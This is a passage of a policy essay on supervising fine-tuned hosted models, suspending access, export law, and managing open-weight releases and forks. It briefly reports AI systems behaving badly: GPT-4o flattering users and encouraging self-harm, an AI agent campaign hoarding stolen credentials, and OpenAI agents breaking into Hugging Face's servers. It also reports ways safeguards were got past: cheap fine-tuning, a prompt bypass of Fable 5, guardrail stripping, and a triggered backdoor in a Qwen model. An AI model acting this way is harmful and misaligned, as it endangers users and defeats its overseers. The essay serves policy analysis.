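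A permissive licence with clear safety guidance and a published test set is probably the better choice for a small model with modest risks. Restrictions are worth including for a large model, because they have little downside and give the developer some leverage over companies with a reputation to protect. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that a restrictive licence should define harmful use, state the consequences of a violation and perhaps require people to accept the terms before they get access. Requiring acceptance helps most with the first recipient, because it gives the developer evidence of a contract.

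## Supervising modifiers who use a hosted model

When the hospital fine-tunes a hosted model, it sends its discharge letters to the host and gets back a name for its new version. It never receives the weights, so it needs the host's cooperation for every summary a clinician requests. This gives the centre leverage as long as the hospital uses the tool.

The hospital can lose its version even if it does nothing wrong. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedule, customers can run a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it may give less if safety requires it. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to maintain.

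OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. The service covers the GPT-4.1 generation, which is well behind current models, but its documentation shows how a host can check a modified version before anyone uses it.

### Checks before use

A host first has to know who its customer is. An account identifies whoever pays, so the host can send the hospital a warning but can't tell which clinician typed a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks of their own. The hospital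 could check nationality more easily than the developer because it has employment records, though it would bear the administrative cost. Identity checks don't reveal what a verified person intends or whether someone else is using that person's stolen password.

Once a host knows its customers, it can give them different levels of access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes an intermediate option, a Cyber Verification Program that organisations can join if their legitimate security work sets off the filters.

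Customers have to apply for graded access and wait for approval, and a newcomer with no track record may find it hard to qualify. The grade is also based on what the host knew when it approved the organisation, so it won't reflect a later change of staff or purpose. For the hospital, a low grade is probably the least burdensome arrangement, because it doesn't need a model that can write attack code to summarise discharge letters.

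The next step is to review the training data. Microsoft hosts OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for GPT-4-era models. Before training starts, an automated scan checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

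Discharge letters might well fail such a scan, because they describe assaults and suicide attempts. Ayala (2025) reported a similar problem in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft forum. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier that needed violent examples. The scan rejected them and the training job failed, even though Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the filters on models in use.

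Passing the scan is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe, because harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals and people can deliberately prepare data that gets past a screen. OpenAI accepts as few as ten training examples. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported in January 2024 that ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

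Testing the finished model is more informative because it can catch damage from any cause. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each new version in 13 categories, including self-harm, hate and illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the version and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and keeps only the verdict on whether it can be deployed.

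A fixed pass mark can hide a large decline. If the host allows a failure rate of 10%, the hospital's model in the earlier example would pass even though fine-tuning raised its failure rate from 2% to 9%. Comparing its score with the original model's would reveal the decline. Tests of general safety categories still cannot show whether a summary contains the right dose, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations. Customers will need other tools to do so, because OpenAI plans to close its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026.

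The host's mistakes also hurt customers. One complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, concerns training data that the customer considered clean but OpenAI rejected without a clear explanation. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset which had passed earlier now produced a failing model with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. A few complaints don't show how often such errors happen, but without reasons and an appeal, the hospital couldn't tell whether its model was damaged or the test was faulty.

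The host runs these data scans and tests only when a customer orders a training job. If the hospital adapts the model with standing instructions or connects it to patient records, there are no new weights for the host to test. As hosts close self-serve fine-tuning, they will have to rely more on monitoring how customers use their models.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Many regulated businesses want "zero data retention", under which the host analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless alone. A thief with a hospital password might send only ordinary-looking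 requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Customers mostly accepted the security argument but could not always let Anthropic read their logs. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Letting another company store such data meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

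Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. The system separates storing the data from searching it:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers for 30 days in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated software periodically scans the stored data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
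3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm and the flagged transcripts but contains none of their text.
4. The customer's security team reads the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back.

Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the conversations, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, a cost that Anthropic's Jon Turow expects to be "immaterial".

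Staff time may cost more. Suppose 2,000 clinicians each hold one session with the model on 20 days a month, and the software wrongly flags one session in 1,000. That makes 40 false alarms a month, which take 20 hours to review at half an hour each. If one real case of misuse occurs each month and the software catches it, 40 of the 41 alarms are false. A large bank can spare staff to review them, but a small clinic may have nobody cleared and trained to do it.

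The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, because a hospital whose account is being used by a thief has every reason to investigate. But if the hospital itself is misusing the model, the alert tips off the people responsible. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that Anthropic receives only monitoring metadata, so it would have little evidence to check a customer's denial against. The contract could require serious or repeated alerts to go to an independent reviewer whom the customer has cleared to read confidential material. Patient attackers are also a problem, because they could spread their activity over more than 30 days.

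OpenAI is trying a different approach called Private Safety Processing, announced in August 2026, which monitors use without retaining prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). It is also testing a way to hide prompts from OpenAI even while its model processes them. This privacy would suit the hospital, but it makes the developer more dependent on automated detectors because no employee can look at a doubtful case.

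### When a cloud company hosts the model

Many customers reach a developer's model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon's Bedrock service and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs Anthropic's monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment. The developer's safety rules then depend on two agreements, one between the developer and the cloud company and one between the cloud company and the hospital.

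A model's developer and the cloud company that hosts it may have different interests. In April 2026, Microsoft made fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini available from more than 13 regions (Microsoft 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform. Microsoft also advertised that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o, with tuned versions of one release running until March 2027. That gives customers more time to move, but it could keep a model in use after its developer has lost confidence in it. A developer that wants to be able to recall a model everywhere needs that right in its agreement with each cloud company.

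Safeguards can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes the filters that block harmful prompts and answers on Azure, and customers can configure all of them. Testing a model on the developer's own service therefore may not show how it behaves elsewhere. A regulator that orders a suspension should send the order to the cloud company as well as the developer, because the cloud company operates the servers.

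### Suspending access

A host can aim a suspension only as narrowly as its information allows.

| What the host suspends | What it has to know | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One password | Which password the thief has | Its owner, until the host issues a new one |
| The hospital's tuned version | That this version is unsafe | Nobody, if the hospital can return to the original model |
| One kind of request | How to recognise it | People whose harmless requests look similar |
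| One customer | Who is behind the account | The wrongdoer's honest colleagues |
| All foreign nationals | Every user's nationality | Foreign users who did nothing wrong |
| The whole model | Nothing about its users | Everyone |

The US order of June 2026 targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were and had to cut off everyone.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

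*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

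The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required a licence for any foreign access. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, saying that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

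Three days later, the department exempted a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable, the public version, stayed off. This makes some sense, because Anthropic and the government knew who the Mythos users were and could readmit them by name, but had no such list of Fable's users.

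The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for nineteen days. Customers who used it through cloud companies had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the model was more restrictive for compliant users when it returned.

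The shutdown was fast, but there is little evidence that it prevented harm, since weaker models that could do the same things stayed online. Anthropic might have contained the problem without interrupting a hospital's summaries by sending a wider range of security requests to the older model while it built the new filter. The government could reply that it had little reason to rely on filters that someone had just bypassed. An independent test within a day or two could have helped settle this, but the order left no time for one.

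The Atlantic Council article proposes public criteria for such orders, a notice period, a right of appeal and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. Legion's model came back in less than 30 days, so the expiry date would not have helped it, but notice and an appeal might have. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval. The bill also requires an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. If Anthropic's description of the bypass is right, the June order would not have met that requirement.

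### Whether access is an export

The order's legality depends on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The department cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on those grounds.

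Export law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Rozenshtein separates three things the department might be trying to control. The weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about them would affect the company's foreign employees and not ordinary users. Some of the model's answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Access to the running model is the most doubtful of the three, and the order covered all access by foreigners. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face.

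The arguments against the government are more specific. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users never see the model's weights or source code, and that under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

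The government could respond that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, which makes access to the model nearly as good as possessing it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

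Congress also seems to have thought the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate's text is narrower. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, says the Senate's version covers only rented computing infrastructure, so it might not reach people who merely send prompts to a model.

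The case against treating access as an export looks stronger, but the courts may never rule on the question, because the department lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Anthropic had obeyed within hours despite its objections. A government can therefore get a hosted model switched off before anyone establishes that it has the power, which is a good reason to write the procedure into law beforehand.

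### Who gets to adapt a model

Close supervision is easiest to justify for models that could do severe damage. Testing a fine-tuned model before use can reveal that it no longer refuses requests it used to refuse, even when a customer such as a hospital doesn't know this. Monitoring can catch a thief whose requests look ordinary one at a time. The Stanford HAI brief warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Without these checks, a developer loses much of the safety advantage of keeping its weights private.

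The main objection to supervision is that it lets a few companies decide who may adapt the best models and for what purpose. OpenAI's retirement schedule gives no safety reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning, and its customers had no vote on the decision. One customer wondered in a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether everybody would end up running the same models that OpenAI releases. Microsoft's longer timetable shows that a second host can reduce this dependence, but it can offer only the models that developers supply.

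Supervision also favours large customers. Anthropic designed its safeguards with more than 100 businesses, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally important. These businesses can assign staff to handle alerts and negotiate who reads their data. If the same conditions apply to everyone, a small clinic may have to buy a finished product from a bigger firm, or download an open-weight model that nobody supervises. If enough modifiers download open-weight models instead, strict supervision of hosted models could increase total risk.

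For a model of modest ability, a host could require safety tests before and after tuning, explain any rejection and have a person reconsider it on appeal. Storing logs and vetting users make more sense for models that can break into well-defended networks. A regulator could also make hosts publish how many tuned models they reject and how many appeals succeed. If most appeals succeeded, that would suggest the screening was blocking useful work.

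## Handling released weights and forks that cannot be recalled

A host can supervise those who modify its model only while the weights stay on its servers. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the company cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, so the release decision is the last point at which it has full control.

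People can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and many others download the altered copies. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports Financial Times figures from May 2026 that over 3,500 models had been altered with one program and downloaded 13 million times in total. The count comes from the program's author, and one person can download many models, so it is a better measure of demand than of the number of users.

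### Testing the model that others will make

Before publishing weights, the developer also has to test the versions that others could make, because tests of the model it ships show only how that model behaves until somebody changes it. The developer can train a copy to comply with harmful requests, set it tasks in fields such as biology and hacking, and compare the results with what people can already do using other public models.

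The AI company Thinking Machines did this before publishing its Inkling models in 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, four outside organisations also tested Inkling for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous scientific and hacking skills, and behaviour that could escape human control. The copies without refusals did about as well on weapons and hacking tasks as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. An outside check would have been most useful for those copies, but the company made and tested them itself.

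Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

A developer should test its model against the most capable group that might modify it and publish a fork, not against the average customer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential modifiers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources close to the original developer's. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, note that once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so tests of the intact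 model are least informative for the largest ones.

Comparing a new model with those already public can also mislead. Suppose each release makes one kind of attack 5% easier than the previous best open model did, and every developer considers 5% negligible. After ten releases, the attack is 63% easier. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A regulator may be better placed to do so, since no single developer is responsible for the total.

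### Releasing in stages, or not at all

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, criticises treating openness as a goal in itself and proposes tiers of release. Tse and colleagues use three zones. A developer may publish the weights in full if even a maliciously altered version would pose a broadly acceptable risk. If the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. If the model crosses a red line for a danger such as biological weapons, the developer should suspend the release.

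Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more customers got access over a network. The company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Thinking Machines describes what each stage is for. Early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same model. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings. Monitored public use shows what kinds of misuse to expect. The developer can stop at any stage. But monitoring will miss people who wait for the download, because they have no reason to reveal their plans on a logged server. Staged release is probably better at giving defenders time than at identifying future attackers.

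A developer could also give users most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server. Casper and colleagues warn that this slows the model down and that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in small models. A developer could instead encrypt the model before releasing it and keep the only means of preparing inputs for it. Current methods for doing this handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example.

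The case for withholding a model is strongest when more testing could still reveal a serious danger. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that its model would enable an attack causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $200 million. Three more months of testing would have an 80% chance of revealing the danger, but the delay would cost users $150 million in lost benefits. Waiting would save $160 million in expected harm, so it is barely worthwhile. If the chance of an attack were 1%, the developer should publish now. In either case, it could launch a hosted model immediately and withdraw it if the danger appeared.

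A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not release models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. But withholding a model disadvantages honest users. A hospital whose rules forbid sending discharge letters to an outside company may need an open-weight model that it can run on its own machines.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

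Most safeguards teach a model not to use something it has already learned, so someone modifying the model can often bring the knowledge back with a little more training. Some developers try to remove the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Casper and colleagues found that when independent testers attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps of further training (a step is one update to the weights).

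A more durable approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword search to find documents containing at least two terms linked to biological threats. One version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the main training documents. Another used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

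The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. These models resisted the training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

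They also withstood harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the safeguards added after training but did not restore the knowledge filtered out of the training data. A modifier like the hospital may accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on discharge letters, but the letters cannot bring back knowledge of pathogens that neither they nor the original training data contained. Filtering would not protect the refusals or stop the model from summarising a dose wrongly.

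The resistance was modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The test questions and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But if one capable group assembles it and publishes the retrained model, everyone else can use that model for free.

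Filtering also fails if a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. The models were also small and fairly weak. By the formula used earlier, training them took about 2.3×10²² FLOP, roughly 1/1,600 of the compute for the developer's model in the worked example.

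Later experiments suggest that filtering can be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

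The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model had learned, not how much retraining an attacker must do. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the word-level filter took about 13 times as many tokens to undo as a leading unlearning method. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, so it is unclear how well the protection would hold in a leading model.

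Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could leave models "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests. Rathi and Radford found some evidence against this. After training to refuse health questions, their best filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one. But it could not reliably distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so developers may struggle to teach such a model to refuse only some medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from many sources.

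Two approaches go further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly pushed a model away from medical text during its main training. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, steered knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics into separate modules that a developer can remove. The researchers, from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. A model with a module removed resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data, but the attack used only about 500,000 tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that send each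 token through only some of their parts. With either method, a developer could train once, publish a reduced model and keep the complete one on its servers for vetted users.

Filtering has had mixed results outside these experiments. Casper and colleagues report that one test found it ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out viral data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well that safeguard resists retraining in such models.

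Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole scientific field, but honest users then lose that field too. A model without medical knowledge would be useless to the hospital. Attack and defence may be even harder to separate in computer security, since both require finding flaws in software.

### Controls that remain after release

Once the weights are public, other organisations have to do most of the enforcement. None of the controls in the table reaches someone who already has a copy, runs it privately on their own hardware and tells nobody.

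| Control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Organisations that check what they install | People who don't check, or who want the altered version |
| Lineage records and tests | Publishers of forks that investigators can examine | Private forks, and modifiers who take the trouble to hide a model's origin |
| Removal by model-sharing sites | People who would have found the fork on that site | Anyone with an existing copy or another source |
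| Rules for hosting companies | Customers who rent computers to run large models | People with their own hardware, and customers of hosts in other countries |
| Export controls | Chip sellers, and developers that have not yet published | Anyone who already has both the weights and the chips |

A signature lets a user confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance published in October 2026, in which Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning to check where a model came from before testing what it does. They also advise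 companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk.

The order matters because safety tests can miss deliberate sabotage. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models so that a secret trigger would make it reveal a software project's passwords. The hospital could run its 1,000 test requests on such a model and find nothing wrong.

The original developer's signature does not cover altered versions, even those made in good faith. Most compressed conversions of Qwen come from people outside Qwen's team, so users need a signature from whoever made the conversion, ideally with the source model's fingerprint. Even then, the signature shows only who published the file. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise companies to watch for new variants and newly reported flaws, and to keep protections they can update quickly, such as filters and human oversight.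 This is realistic for a hospital with a security team but less so for a small clinic.

Lineage tests can help identify a fork's origin when its publisher has not recorded it. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, and others that hide an identifying mark in the weights before release. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both kinds with some effort. The tests should still work on forks from careless publishers, who are probably far more common than those trying to evade them. If a developer discovered a serious flaw, a model-sharing site could use such tests to warn the publishers of every descendant, including descendants whose descriptions don't mention the original model. Each publisher would then decide whether to fix the flaw.

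A model-sharing site can also take a fork down, but Casper and colleagues report that sites struggle to find models that break their rules. Computing power may not be the main obstacle. If an automated check took one chip-hour per model, checking Hugging Face's 2,500 new models a day would keep about 104 chips busy, although tests that include retraining would need many more.

Deciding what to remove is harder, because both security researchers and criminals can use a model that refuses nothing. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value. Use restrictions often disappear as people modify models, so a site that relies on the licence shown beside a fork will also miss some violations.

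Rules for hosting companies become more useful as models grow. At one byte per weight, the 400-billion-parameter model needs 400 gigabytes, which fills five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who wanted to run it would have to rent computers, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a good laptop. Tse and colleagues think the main controls left after release are identity checks and monitoring by distribution platforms and companies that deploy models. A company that offers a ready-to-use model knows which one its customers are using and can check its signature, but a company that rents out bare machines may not know unless it inspects its customers' files.

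Export controls can restrict weights before publication, or the chips needed to train and run models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because a seller has to deliver a physical object to each buyer. An order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 could not disable copies of weights already abroad, and US controls on weights would have little effect on a model that a foreign company trains and publishes.

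### The 2026 dispute over open weights

A Chinese model set off the main political dispute. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

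Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying a leading developer's prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but oppose a ban. They say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure whose faults outsiders might not detect.

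Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His main concern was that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful AI, with or without open weights. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy leading models through large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

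Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. NVIDIA, whose chief executive led the campaign for the letter, sells chips to people who run their own models. Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models but signed the letter, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-interest. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

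The two sides disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. CBS News reports a case that supports the signatories. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. Amodei gives a counterexample from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

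Both could be right about their own examples. A company can often fix software soon after someone finds a flaw, but nobody can do the same for people's immune systems. Filtering also looks most promising in biology, where defence is slowest. It looks less promising for hacking, but there defenders can at least use the same models as attackers. A release policy should therefore treat biological and hacking dangers differently.

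Mandatory testing would be a smaller step than a ban, but it could have the same result for a particular model. The developer of a hosted model that fails a test can add monitoring or limit who uses it, but if an open-weight model fails and the developer cannot fix it, the only effective response is to keep the weights private. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for products a company can recall, but with published weights the demonstration may come too late. Regulators could reduce the burden of testing by exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests.

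### Licensing publication and the First Amendment

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people seek official permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

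*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is an established model for such protections. In that film censorship case, the US Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and proof from the censor that it could lawfully ban the film. A regulator that built similar rules into a licensing system for weights would lose little if courts later decided that weights are not speech. The quick decision might be the hardest requirement to meet, because testing how a model behaves after retraining takes longer than watching a film.

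Henderson and Lemley's argument about copyright also bears on this question. If nobody writes a model's weights, a developer will find it harder to present them as its own expression. The First Amendment could still protect their release, since it can also protect people who publish information they did not create.

### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Rules for open weights also have to specify who should do what after release. Slater uses California's age-verification law to illustrate the principle that duties should match knowledge and control. The law requires companies that provide operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range on to apps. Volunteers who maintain free operating systems often have no user accounts through which to do this. Legislators therefore exempted distributors whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software.

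The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, makes a similar distinction. It largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support software companies use commercially. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain flaws that attackers are exploiting, but it does not face the fines that manufacturers do.

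A steward's duties would suit a non-profit that maintains a small open-weight model, or a group that publishes conversions, but they would be too light for the developer of a highly capable model. That developer gives up control of the model by choosing to publish the weights, so its main duties should apply before release, when it can still test, filter or withhold the model. After release, it could reasonably be required to sign its files, publish its safety tests and warn users about serious flaws, without having to monitor strangers.

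Model-sharing sites and hosting companies should have duties over what they store or run, especially once someone has told them about a dangerous fork. Anyone who posts a fork should also have duties, because they know what has changed and control the upload, even if those duties are hard to enforce.

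## Binding subsidiaries, partners and contractors

A developer that keeps its weights private still gives many people access to the model. Subsidiaries build products on it, partners run it on their own servers, and contractors test it and rate its answers. The developer knows who these organisations are and has agreements with nearly all of them, so it can bind them more tightly than it could bind someone who forks an open model. It has to set and enforce most of these rules itself, because California's SB 53 includes a developer's affiliates only when counting revenue.

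### Who counts as an affiliate

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. For a developer, that means its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies.

The Act doesn't define control. US securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or other means. A California court might use that test. The table applies the test to four organisations that deal with a developer.

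| Organisation | Does the developer control it? | Affiliate? | What binds it to safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Yes, by appointing the whole board | Yes | Ownership, and any limits the parent puts on the board's powers |
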